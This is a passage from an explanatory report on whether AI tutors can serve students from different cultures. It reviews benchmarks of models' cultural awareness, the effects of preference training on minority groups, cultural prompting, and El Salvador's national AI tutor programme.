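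Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted grammatical features instead of asking readers, and found that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B often underused or misused them. Llama used the habitual "be" only 14 per cent as often as people did. When asked to speak as African Americans about their lives, the models often described absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball. A tutor that told such stories when using dialect would be much worse than one that kept to standard English.

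The best evidence that a dialect can help students learn comes from a 2013 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, which predates today's language models. Third-graders who were native speakers of African American English worked with a virtual peer that followed one of three patterns of dialect use. They did best in science when the peer used the dialect throughout. This was a single experiment with young children, and the peer acted as a classmate rather than a teacher.

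The researchers saw the dialect as compatible with standard English. A grant description on Grantome, a website that lists research funding, includes better use of standard English among the outcomes to measure. It also describes a plan for children to program the virtual peer themselves, to practise switching between the dialect and standard English.

When The Hechinger Report profiled Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon, who led work on a virtual child called Alex, it found that both Black and white educators still resisted any use of Black English in school. Samantha Finkelstein, also at Carnegie Mellon, responded by involving teachers in the design, partly to see whether this would change their views of the dialect.

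A school that wants to try a dialect-speaking character could do the same with teachers and families, and have speakers of the dialect review what the character writes. Starting with a classmate character in a science activity would be safer than starting with the tutor that marks essays. The tutor can use standard English by default and understand whatever the student writes, with a setting that lets the student change how it replies.

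## Recognising and respecting cultural norms in conversation

Two students can write "I think I understand" in standard English and mean different things. One has followed the explanation, while the other is lost but considers it rude to tell a teacher that the explanation failed. A tutor can understand every word and still respond badly, because a good reply depends on what the student regards as normal between a teacher and a learner.

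### Norms that matter in a lesson

Some students expect a teacher to say plainly that an answer is wrong, and they take a softened correction as a sign that the mistake hardly matters. Others find blunt correction humiliating. Praise such as "Brilliant!" after a routine step may encourage one student and embarrass another. Students also differ on whether they may tell a teacher that she is mistaken, which matters because AI tutors make mistakes. Some topics are sensitive for reasons that aren't apparent from the conversation. Examples include reproduction in biology, and family trees for a student whose father has just died.

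Cultural norms affect whether students ask for help. Carnegie Mellon University's Eberly Center, which advises teaching staff, explains in *Students' cultures shape their help-seeking behavior* that some students fear losing face with the professor or being shamed in front of others, and that some associate asking for help with weakness. These students may not come in when a teacher writes "see me" on their work. Similarly, they may not ask an AI tutor for help when it ends each message with "Let me know if you have questions".

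Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, measured how such expectations vary. They prepared 48 short conversations in English about situations such as giving critical feedback or discussing achievements. Each had five possible replies that said the same thing in different styles. In one conversation, a friend explains how failing an exam changed his study routine, and the replies range from boastful to humble. Three people from each of eight countries picked the most suitable reply, and the researchers turned their choices into an accepted range for each country. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose a reply for each country. On average, their choices fell within the accepted range 64 per cent of the time for America and 49 per cent for India.

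Accepting a range is sensible, but it makes the scores hard to compare. If a country's range covers three of the five styles, a model that picks at random will be right 60 per cent of the time. Countries whose raters disagreed have wider ranges, so models can score well on them more easily. The finding that norms changed with the relationship is more useful. Indian raters expected more thanks at work than within the family, so a tutor can't rely on a single "Indian style", even with one person. The conversations covered family, work and everyday life, but not lessons.

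### The same software in different classrooms

Before language models existed, researchers had field evidence that students in different places use tutoring software differently. For *Collaboration in Cognitive Tutor Use in Latin America* (2012), Ogan, Walker and colleagues observed more than 700 students over twelve weeks in schools in Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica. The students used a maths program from Carnegie Mellon University that gives hints and feedback on each step of a problem. Local teachers and researchers had helped translate and adapt it. In Brazil, for example, they replaced a lemonade stand with people selling coconut water on the beach.

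The designers had assumed that each student would work alone. In suburban American schools, students mostly did, spending 78 per cent of their time working on their own and 4 per cent talking about the work with a teacher or classmate. The Latin American students worked together, matched their pace to one another's and often left their own computers. The program estimates what a student knows from the steps she enters, so if a classmate supplies the steps, the estimate is wrong, and better translation could not fix this.

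Local teaching habits fit this pattern. Teachers at the Brazilian school encouraged students to collaborate even in assessments, and those at the Mexican school let students chat during lectures because they expected the talk to turn to maths eventually. A shortage of equipment may also have contributed, since only 12 of the 22 computers in the Brazilian school's lab worked and classes had 20 to 40 students.

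*Towards Understanding How to Assess Help-Seeking Behavior Across Cultures* (2015) describes separate statistical models for Costa Rica, the Philippines and the United States that link how students sought help to how much they learned. When the researchers applied each model to the other two countries, the models carried over to some degree between the United States and the Philippines, but not between either of those countries and Costa Rica. The researchers suggest that Costa Rican students got much of their help from one another, which the software couldn't record. If so, a tutor that interpreted their silence as understanding or a lack of effort would have misjudged them.

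### From a national average to one student

Published scores for whole countries can fail to predict such differences. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on "power distance", the extent to which people accept unequal authority. The United States and Costa Rica score close together on this scale, and the Philippines scores far higher. A developer who relied on it would have wrongly expected American and Costa Rican students to be the pair that sought help in similar ways. Hofstede's scores for individualism fit the result a little better, but the developer would have had no way of knowing beforehand which scale to use.

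Even an accurate average is a poor guide to one person. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) bases part of the answer key for its test of cultural competence on World Values Survey views that more than 80 per cent of a country's respondents shared. Up to one person in five still disagrees with each view. If a tutor relies on five such views, each with 80 per cent support and independent of the others, it will be right about all five for only a third of students (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real attitudes cluster, so the true share would be higher, but the tutor still couldn't tell which students it had misjudged.

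### Four steps from a cue to a reply

Suppose an AI science tutor asks a student to measure her pulse before and after lunch every day this week, and she answers that she will do it at iftar. To reply well, the tutor has to recognise iftar as the meal with which Muslims break the day's fast after sunset during Ramadan, infer that the student is probably fasting, and move the measurements to the evening.

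Each step can fail separately. The tutor may miss the word "iftar" because the rest of the message is about pulse rates, or it may fail to interpret the word correctly. It may infer that another student is fasting because his name is Ahmed. It may also wish the first student a blessed Ramadan but then give her a results table with a column for lunch, although she is fasting.

Several recent benchmarks cover parts of this sequence. None of them is a test of tutoring.

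### Noticing and knowing

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise cultural sensitivities hidden in innocent requests. They selected 20 sensitivities for each of ten countries, such as the Turkish view that throwing bread away is disrespectful. For each one, they used a language model to write longer requests in the local language, in which the user wants help with something else and mentions the sensitive detail only in passing. Native speakers chose the final 1,000 requests. A model got credit only if it explicitly recognised the sensitivity.

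When a short message contained little besides the offending plan, ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2 per cent of the time on average. In longer requests, the average fell to 49.9 per cent, and all ten models did worse. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while working on another task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the longer requests with 76.1 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 72.7. GPT-5.4 scored 64.4 and Llama 4 Maverick 11.5. Across the models, recognition was highest for the United States (69.5 per cent) and lowest for India (37.7) and Türkiye (38.5). Choosing a model built for one country does not easily solve the problem, since most of the 27 such models that Choi and colleagues tested scored below 15 per cent.

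Every request in the test contains a cultural sensitivity, so the score does not penalise false alarms. A model that raised taboos at every opportunity could score well but frustrate students in a lesson. The test also requires the model to recognise the sensitivity explicitly, which suits an adviser better than a tutor. A tutor may do best to change a detail without comment.

SocialCC tests whether a model notices a cultural conflict separately from whether it knows the relevant cultural facts. In its 3,060 scenarios, which cover 60 countries, one model plays a character who creates a cultural conflict, and the model under test plays someone who has to deal with it. In one scenario, a colleague suggests a meeting on 27 April, which is a public holiday (King's Day) for the Dutch member of the team. The tested model gets a point for awareness if it notices the conflict. The colleague then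 asks about the date, which tests knowledge, and finally proposes something, such as working overtime on the holiday, that conflicts with a widely held Dutch value.

GPT-4o showed knowledge of the relevant custom or date in 60.7 per cent of cases but detected only 44.8 per cent of the conflicts. GPT-4.1 detected 69.2 per cent of the conflicts but showed the relevant knowledge in only 58.1 per cent of cases. A model can detect a conflict without this knowledge by applying a custom from another culture. Some models avoided chrysanthemums as a gift for a Dutch friend because the flowers are associated with death in China, without showing knowledge of the Dutch custom. Wu and colleagues count this as a sign of competence, and it gave the right answer here, but the same reasoning would fail with any flower that means different things in the two countries.

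Estimates of models' cultural knowledge depend heavily on the questions. Even small models got more than 80 per cent right on the multiple-choice questions in *AdaCultureSafe*, which come from etiquette guides and similar sources. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 14 languages, and in most of them the model has to infer the culture from the wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5 per cent, and scored 37.9 per cent without search. Lin and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and dropped any that every set-up answered correctly, so the scores understate how models do on ordinary questions. An AI tutor is probably reliable on Ramadan but much less so on how a particular region runs its school leaving exams.

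### Judging whether a norm applies

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which norms a particular person follows. They invented 60 people, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They randomly chose which of the culture's values each person holds, then derived the person's norms from those values.

One Afghan norm is that a person may hesitate to ask questions, based on two values: respect for authority and hierarchy, and politeness and harmony. Each value counts as +1 if the person holds it and −1 if she doesn't. Someone who holds both averages 1 and follows the norm, someone who holds only one averages 0 and is neutral, and someone who holds neither averages −1 and avoids it. If each person has an independent 50% chance of holding each value, only a quarter of these "Afghan" people will hesitate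 to ask questions.

Each person has had 18 earlier conversations with an assistant, which reveal her norms through her manner and passing remarks. She never states where she comes from, though she may write "Namaste" or mention halal food. The tested model then answers 52 health questions from online forums, and GPT-5.2 checks each answer against a list of recommendations that fit her norms. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, with these results:

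| What GPT-5.2 received | Success with norms the person follows | Success with norms the person avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The question and a list of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.2 scored 47.3 per cent in the right-hand column without knowing anything about the person. A standard answer makes few cultural accommodations, so it suits people who don't want any. The earlier conversations added only about four points. The decent scores in that column therefore mostly reflect a lack of adaptation rather than resistance to stereotypes, and the models adapted least to the people who followed the most norms.

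Listing the norms made some models less successful with norms the person avoids. DeepSeek-R1's success with these norms fell from 46.0 per cent when it was given the earlier conversations to 27.7 per cent when it was given the list, even though the list specified which norms the person avoids. Its success with norms the person follows rose from 4.4 to 23.7 per cent. Mentioning a norm may be enough to make a model include it in its answer. This is a warning for schools that plan to use cultural prompting, which means telling a model which culture to answer for.

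The percentages deserve little weight. A good answer about a skin rash may have no reason to mention family elders, yet the omission could still count as a failure on the checklist. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator 64 per cent of the time and with another 62 per cent, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time.

### Changing the reply

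*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) most resembles a tutoring session in form, because its simulated users reveal their situation over several messages. The users belong to 58 subgroups in ten East and Southeast Asian regions. The researchers ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models, half in English and half in a local language. The assistant sees only the conversation, while the LLM judge also has a list of taboos and unsafe suggestions.

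In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father wants a hotel to confirm in writing the arrangements for a tea ceremony before his child's wedding. He mentions "ritual items", and the assistant drafts a clause allowing them. He doesn't explain until his next message that they include incense, and he complains that the assistant missed the fire risk. The assistant could have avoided this mistake by asking what the items were.

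On average, the models avoided every taboo on the judge's list in 81.2 per cent of conversations, with GPT-5.4 highest at 91.0 and Mistral Small lowest at 68.4. But a bland reply can also avoid every taboo, so these figures need to be compared with the helpfulness scores, which averaged 3.44 out of 5, against 4.02 for harmlessness. GPT-5 mini scored highest for overall quality, but it also simulated the users and judged the conversations. Its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90.1 per cent of the time, which is a lenient measure of agreement on a five-point scale.

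GPT-5 mini's help hardly varied with the user's gender, but scores for the best-served and worst-served subgroups differed by 0.165 points. Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia were among the subgroups with lower scores. Tan, Zheng and colleagues warn against treating their subgroup labels as rules about how real people behave.

In SocialCC, GPT-4o achieved its goal but ignored the other person's norms in 50.4 per cent of conversations, and achieved it while respecting those norms in 49.3 per cent. It gave up the goal out of respect in only about one conversation in 800. An AI tutor may likewise ignore a student's norms in order to finish the problem.

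AdaCultureSafe tried to connect knowledge to behaviour by training Llama 3.1 8B on hostile questions about Chinese customs. The model was trained to prefer respectful answers that used relevant knowledge over offensive or generic ones. Its average respect score across 22 countries rose from 55.6 to 67.6. Before training, the model had agreed with a user that Vietnamese ancestor worship might be "a moral failing", but afterwards it explained what the practice means to families.

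The researchers credit the improvement to the use of cultural knowledge. But all the training material was Chinese, and the score rose by 12.6 points for China, 12.8 for Vietnam and 14.7 for South Korea. The model may instead have learned a better general way of handling hostile questions. That would be useful in a tutor, but a student who has to write a critical essay about a tradition needs help with the criticism as well as an explanation of why people value the tradition.

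### What carries over to lessons

The scenarios in these benchmarks involve gifts, meetings, weddings and illness. None involve learning, and the strongest models tested now have successors, so the percentages can't be applied to tutors. However, AI tutors probably also miss cultural norms in conversation that they can describe when asked. If models overlook a cultural detail while planning a dinner, they are likely to overlook one while checking algebra, especially when they also have to follow a long system prompt.

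The scoring applies less well to tutoring. CCBench counts a response as successful when the model accommodates a norm that the user follows. But a student who never questions a teacher may copy down the tutor's mistake, and if the tutor accommodates her by not inviting objections, the mistake stays in her notes. Some teachers would say that learning to challenge an argument is part of the curriculum, whatever a student's family thinks of it, while others would object that a school should not replace a family's manners with its own. In most lessons, the tutor can avoid choosing between these views by admitting that it sometimes makes mistakes and asking the student which line of the solution she would check first. She can then examine its work without having to contradict it.

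Norms about teachers may not apply to software. A student who would lose face by asking a question in class may ask a program the same question five times, because nobody is watching. This advantage disappears if classmates gather round the screen, as they might have done in the schools that Ogan and colleagues visited.

### One algebra mistake and two replies

A fourteen-year-old is solving 3(x − 4) = 18. Earlier in the session, she mentioned that her family was cooking for Tết, the Vietnamese New Year. Now she writes, "Sorry to bother you, teacher. I think I understand." Her working is 3x − 4 = 18, so x = 22/3. She has multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4.

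In the stereotyping version, the tutor draws conclusions about the student from Tết and the apology. It writes that many Vietnamese students find it hard to question a teacher and that she needn't worry, and it praises her hard work. Then, to spare her embarrassment, it gives her the corrected line, 3x − 12 = 18, and the answer, x = 10.

The mathematics is right, and the tutor may be right that her family is Vietnamese. But it has no evidence that she is afraid of teachers. She may have apologised because this was her ninth question of the evening. The tutor has assumed a nationality she never stated and explained her behaviour to her as a national trait. It has also done the work for her without explaining why the 4 has to be multiplied too.

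In the other version, the tutor tells her it's no bother and asks her to put 22/3 back into 3(x − 4). She gets 10 instead of 18, so she can see for herself that something is wrong. The tutor then asks whether she wants it to point to the line with the problem or would rather look for it herself. She asks for the line, so the tutor points to it and asks what the 3 does to the 4. For the rest of the session, it points to the line first.

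This tutor still needs some knowledge of conversational norms. Without it, the tutor might have taken "I think I understand" at face value and praised the student for finishing. But it doesn't need a theory about Vietnam, because students everywhere write that when they are unsure. The tutor doesn't discuss Tết, since the festival has nothing to do with the equation.

When asked how she wants to be corrected, a student who defers to teachers may say that any way is fine, and most students would soon tire of being asked before every correction. Choosing between two specific kinds of help is easier than answering "How do you like to be corrected?", and asking once a session is probably enough. If the student leaves the decision to the tutor, it can start with a hint and see what she does. If she ignores the hint and asks which line is wrong, she has shown that she prefers a more direct correction.

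## Whether one model can serve students from many cultures

In the better version of the algebra lesson, the tutor asked a student one question and then changed how it corrected her, though the model itself stayed the same. Whether a single model can serve students from many cultures therefore depends on what "a single model" means. It could mean that every student's tutor runs on the same weights, which are the numbers a company sets when it trains a model. It could also mean that the tutor behaves the same way towards everyone, or that a whole school system uses one company's product.

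"One model" can mean the same weights, the same behavior or the same product, and one of these can be true without the others. The same weights can produce blunt corrections for one student and hints for another, because a reply also depends on the system prompt and the conversation. Two companies' models can have different weights and still both comment on an English learner's verbs while neglecting her argument. A product can also contain several models, or switch to a new one during the school year.

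### One product across a country

El Salvador comes closest to the third meaning. In December 2025, xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. The tutoring would adjust to each student's "pace, preferences, and mastery level". El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (2026) reports that the wider reform had reached more than 1,000 schools by September 2026. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the reform began in ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, and aims to reach about 500,000 students.

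El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as developers in addition to xAI. The schools also received teacher training, materials and better internet connections.

In a pilot with 171 schools, 1,198 students took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test, and scored about the same as the German and Swedish averages. President Nayib Bukele has said that the AI tutors alone do not explain these scores. *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (Periódico Equilibrium, 2026) reports that the World Bank, which supports the reform, notes that the results do not yet represent the whole school system. An average of only about seven students per school took the test, so the results depend heavily on which students took it.

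An average also can't show whether the tutors serve everyone. El Salvador is less diverse than many countries, but it has Indigenous communities, and some of its students grew up in the United States. A boy who has just moved from Los Angeles may speak Spanish with his grandmother but never have done fractions in it, and he could fall behind even if the national average rises. The tutor's Spanish may also differ from its students' Spanish. Salvadorans commonly call a friend *vos* where Mexicans say *tú*, and a model trained on Spanish from many countries may well favour *tú*.

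When every school uses one product, its faults reach every school. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on the social network X after a change to its instructions, and xAI had to delete them. A similar change to a national tutor could affect every classroom at once. A correction would spread just as quickly, though, and no ministry could correct thousands of human teachers that fast.

### What one style for everyone costs

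An invented example shows the disadvantage of a tutor behaving the same way towards everyone. In one school, 70 per cent of students belong to a group whose norm is direct correction, such as "Line two is wrong." The other 30 per cent belong to a group whose norm is a hint that lets the student find the mistake. Norms describe groups imperfectly, so in each group 70 per cent of students prefer their own group's style and 30 per cent prefer the other.

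If the tutor corrects everyone directly, it suits 70 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one. Over the whole school, that is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent.

The tutor could also guess each student's group, for example from her name, and use that group's style. If it guesses correctly nine times out of ten, it suits 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent, of each group. The last row of the table is for a tutor that asks students which style they want. It is based on the assumption that six students in ten answer clearly and get what they want, and the rest get direct correction.

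| What the tutor does | Suits, larger group | Suits, smaller group | Suits, whole school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects everyone directly | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Guesses the group, 90% accurate | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Guesses the group perfectly | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Asks, and 60% answer clearly | 88% | 72% | 83% |

Guessing students' ethnicity more than doubles the share of the smaller group that the tutor suits. In the larger group, that share falls by four percentage points, because the tutor misjudges a tenth of them. If the guesses were less than 70 per cent accurate, one style for everyone would suit more students across the school. Even if the tutor always guessed correctly, it would suit only 70 per cent of students, because students in the same group don't all prefer the same style. Asking students what they prefer can raise that figure.

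Asking students what they prefer works less well if those who most need to be asked won't answer. If only four in ten of the smaller group said what they wanted, the tutor would suit 58 per cent of that group, still nearly twice as many as if it corrected everyone directly. The example also assumes that a style suits a student who prefers it, but some students prefer a style that teaches them less, so a student who always wants the corrected line should sometimes get a hint instead.

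### Why training favours the larger group

Nobody at an AI company has to choose the majority's style for a model to adopt it. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing two replies and picking the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of reply that wins. It usually assumes that the chance of reply A beating reply B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

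P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the invented school, 58 per cent of students prefer direct correction. If all the students acted as raters, the reward model would score the direct reply higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Its training data would include the students' choices but not who made them, so the model would apply the same difference to every student.

The company then adjusts the tutor towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. If the tutor originally used the two styles equally often, training that fully balances score against penalty gives:

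share of direct corrections = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.32/β))

Here β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the tutor corrects directly 58 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. When β is 0.1, it does so 96 per cent of the time, so the tutor almost always does what only a modest majority of the raters preferred. The raters are also unlikely to include many schoolchildren, so their majority preference may not be the students' own.

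Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a general limit on models trained on one shared reward. For a particular group, such a model must fall short of one trained on that group's own preferences by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences move away from everyone else's, and shrinks as the group supplies more of the data.

The proof assumes that people belong to distinct groups, that the members of each group share one set of preferences, and that their choices follow the formula above. It also treats a reply's score as a weighted sum of its features. Real students don't fall into such uniform groups, and companies now train models with written principles and several kinds of reward as well as people's comparisons of replies. More importantly, the result concerns a reward that can't distinguish the groups. If the conversation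 includes a student's request for hints, even a single reward model can learn to score hints higher for her. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against responding to every student in the same way than against using one model for all of them.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In tests with GPT-2 and Tulu 2 7B, both long out of date, this improved results for minority groups by more than 33 per cent without worsening results for the majority. This was possible partly because the groups' preferences were compatible. In the GPT-2 test, for example, one group wanted positive text and the other wanted short text.

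When preferences are truly opposite, following the same principle suits fewer students overall. In the invented school, a tutor that couldn't tell its students apart would serve the worse-off group best by choosing a style at random for each student. It would then suit half of each group, and the share suited across the whole school would fall from 58 to 50 per cent. But many conflicts over feedback are more like the one between positive and short answers, where one answer can be both. For example, a tutor can say plainly and kindly that line two is wrong.

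### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three goals that developers could pursue instead of giving a model one average manner. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of politically acceptable opinions. A model has steerable pluralism if a user can get it to answer from a chosen perspective. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer about as often as people in a given population do.

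Each suits a different part of tutoring. Overton pluralism fits a history lesson in which scholars disagree about why an empire fell. It can also help in arithmetic, because schools in different countries set out long division differently, and a tutor can accept any correct layout. But showing three layouts to a child who is struggling with one would make things worse.

Distributional pluralism would be a poor way to correct mistakes. If a tutor matched the invented school's preferences by correcting a random 58 per cent of students directly and giving hints to the other 42 per cent, it would suit only about 51 per cent of them. Correcting everyone directly would suit 58 per cent. Matching a distribution is more useful when a tutor generates a set of problems, because the names and roles should vary. Maria would then have been much less likely to be the weak student in story after story.

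Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that training on human preferences reduces distributional pluralism. Several models matched the spread of people's survey answers less closely after this training. This fits the arithmetic of β, which turns a 58–42 split into a 96–4 split.

For feedback and conversation, steerable pluralism is the most useful of the three because it lets one model behave differently for different students. It raises the question of who steers the model. The school can do it through the system prompt, the tutor can guess what the student wants, or the student can say what she wants.

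### Telling the model which culture to answer for

Cultural prompting, which means naming a culture in a model's instructions, is the easiest way to steer its answers. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with large international surveys of people's values. Without any cultural instruction, the models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. This brought the three newest models' answers closer to the survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories.

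OpenAI has since replaced all five models, so these figures are out of date. Even with the three newest of the five, the prompt did not improve results for 19 to 29 per cent of the places. A tutor also has to teach an individual student, who may differ from the average person in her country.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) explains part of why such prompts work. Models often give answers that suit the English-speaking world even when the question is in another language. The same models give the local answer much more often when the prompt names the culture, so the local knowledge was already in the model. A school that tests a tutor with the country named in every question will therefore overestimate how often students get local answers when they don't name it.

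Naming the culture also made the answers less varied and more stereotyped. Steering the model's internal state, as with dialect, kept more variety, but few schools can do that.

Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, asked 36 Chinese Americans to rate replies to messages from family caregivers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote replies with and without an extra sentence in the system prompt that told the model to consider the caregivers' Chinese background and to use language, values and a communication style that fit Chinese culture.

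For GPT-4o, the sentence raised the average rating for cultural relevance from 2.96 to 3.63 out of 5 and for empathy from 3.52 to 3.94. Nineteen of the 36 liked these replies best, while five preferred GPT-4o's replies without the sentence. DeepSeek-V3's ratings improved only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance. The researchers had developed the rest of the prompt on GPT models, which may explain the difference. A school that changes its model should therefore test its cultural instructions again.

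Xie and colleagues conclude that the replies seemed more empathetic because they fitted the culture better. That may be right, but the same people rated both empathy and cultural fit, so someone who simply liked a reply might have rated it higher on both.

The choice of messages also favoured the method. Community partners wrote 144, and the researchers kept 45 with a rich cultural context, leaving out ones like a complaint that hospital bills cause headaches. Most messages to a maths tutor are like that complaint, with little cultural context. The participants also really were Chinese American, whereas a tutor that infers a student's culture from a surname will sometimes be wrong.

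The earlier research that Xie and colleagues review had mixed results. One group of researchers found that cultural details in a prompt also changed answers to questions unrelated to culture, and wondered whether the whole effect was a placebo. A school can easily check for this. If adding to the prompt that a student is Norwegian changes how the tutor explains long division, some of what looks like adaptation is just the model reacting to extra words.

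### Why role-play was not enough

Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, compared several ways of adapting a model. They built CultureCare, a collection of 462 posts from the discussion site Reddit by Arab, Chinese, German and Jewish people in distress. Annotators from each culture marked the passages where culture mattered, such as a father's strictness or a broken engagement. Three small open models then wrote replies under different instructions, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored them. These are the average scores for cultural awareness, out of 5:

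| Instructions to the model | Aya Expanse 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Play someone from the writer's culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Follow guidelines for counselling across cultures | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Use the annotators' notes on the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All three together | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Role-play raised the cultural score a little, but emotional support stayed level or fell slightly in all three models. The guidelines and the notes improved both. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple role-play is insufficient, which is fair overall, although Llama scored higher for cultural awareness with role-play than with either the guidelines or the notes alone. Combining all three gave the best cultural scores on average, but Llama's score for the German posts fell from 2.67 to 2.58.

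People from the four cultures also compared the replies. They always ranked either the notes alone or the combination that included them first for cultural awareness, regardless of which model had written the replies. Information about the particular writer's situation helped most reliably, but a person had found and marked it. A tutor would have to find it by itself, and the ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested missed about half of the sensitivities hidden in longer requests. The gains from the notes are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a school could expect.

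Both experiments concern emotional support, so only part of them carries over to teaching. Their most useful lesson for a tutor is that a specific detail from the student's own message helps more than the name of her culture. The effect of any instruction probably also depends on the model it is given to. The size of the gains doesn't carry over, because readers judged single replies by whether they felt understood, and no one in either experiment had to learn anything. Feeling understood may be all a person in distress needs from a reply, but a student also has to find out why her answer is wrong.

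In a lesson, the scoring could reward a tutor for showing cultural knowledge that the student doesn't need. One post comes from a 17-year-old in Sudan who wants to control his anger, can't see a therapist because of the stigma, and is thinking of taking up boxing. A reply printed in the paper tells him that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic. The reply shows cultural knowledge, but he hadn't asked what his culture expects, and he presumably already knows.

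### Hiding the student's background

A school could instead tell the tutor nothing about who the student is. In most of the paired-profile tests, stated cues changed the models' explanations or feedback, often without any educational reason, and withholding those cues would prevent the tutor from reacting to them. It would also protect privacy, since the vendor wouldn't learn a child's immigration history. And it would cost almost nothing, unlike most other remedies.

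The case against hiding the label is that the model still receives the student's name, her dialect and the festival in her essay, and nobody has chosen these cues for their usefulness. Nor does hiding the label make the tutor neutral, because a tutor that knows nothing about a student falls back on its default manner, which training has fitted to the majority of the raters. In the table for the invented school, the row for this default shows the tutor suiting 30 per cent of the smaller group.

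Hiding a student's background can also remove useful facts, such as a newcomer's slow reading in English. A school can keep these facts by describing the student's needs instead of labelling her. Instead of "immigrant, first language Portuguese", it could write in the system prompt that the student reads English slowly, follows mathematics at her year level, and learned to write decimals with a comma. These details are more useful to the model and less likely to lead to stereotyping. This approach would also help a student from Ohio who reads slowly, and nobody would have to work out which group she belongs to.

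The choice can differ by task. When the tutor marks an essay, it needs the essay and the marking criteria, but rarely the student's name. When it explains a topic, it can use the list of needs, provided the student can see and correct it. The school should still keep background information outside the tutor so that it can check whether one group is learning less than another.

### Local material, extra training and local models

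Some problems have little to do with the student's identity and may arise only because the tutor lacks local knowledge, such as how a province marks its leaving examination. Retrieval can supply this knowledge. Software searches documents the school has chosen and adds the most relevant pages to the prompt before the model replies. This remedy is the easiest to inspect because a teacher can read the documents. The teacher can also correct a mistake the same day and remove a story if the community that owns it withdraws permission.

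Retrieval finds only written material that the search can match to the question. If a student writes that she'll measure her pulse at iftar, a search for material on heart rate may miss the school's page about Ramadan. Retrieval also does little to change a model's manner, so a model with the right syllabus can still praise every line a student writes.

A developer could instead train the model further on material from one community. With LoRA, a school system could keep one large model and switch small sets of extra weights for different students. But someone must then decide which set each student gets, which brings back the problem of guessing the student's group. A boy with a Finnish mother and a Somali father would fit both sets or neither. Training can also improve one gap while worsening another. Tuning TutorRL-7B for teaching narrowed the income gap but widened the gap for first language.

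The most thorough remedy is a separate model for each country or community. This can make sense for a language that large companies neglect, and it lets people decide what the model learns from, as Te Hiku Media did with its speech recognition for Māori. Some developers start with existing models, as the SeaLLMs team did when it trained them further to capture more of the languages and customs of Southeast Asia.

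For most schools, though, choosing a local model means accepting weaker mathematics, because a small team rarely has the data or computing power to match the best general models. A tutor that knows a student's festivals is of little use if it gets her algebra wrong. Local models aren't reliably better on culture either, since most of the country-specific ones that Choi and colleagues tested did badly. A national model may also mainly reflect its country's majority, so one trained on the preferences of people across El Salvador could still fit the boy from Los Angeles as badly as Grok does.

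It therefore seems best to start with a strong general model, a short list of each student's needs and a collection of local documents. Extra training is worthwhile mainly where the model handles the student's language badly, as with Telugu or Tigrinya, because prompts can't fully make up for that.

### Noticing ignorance and asking

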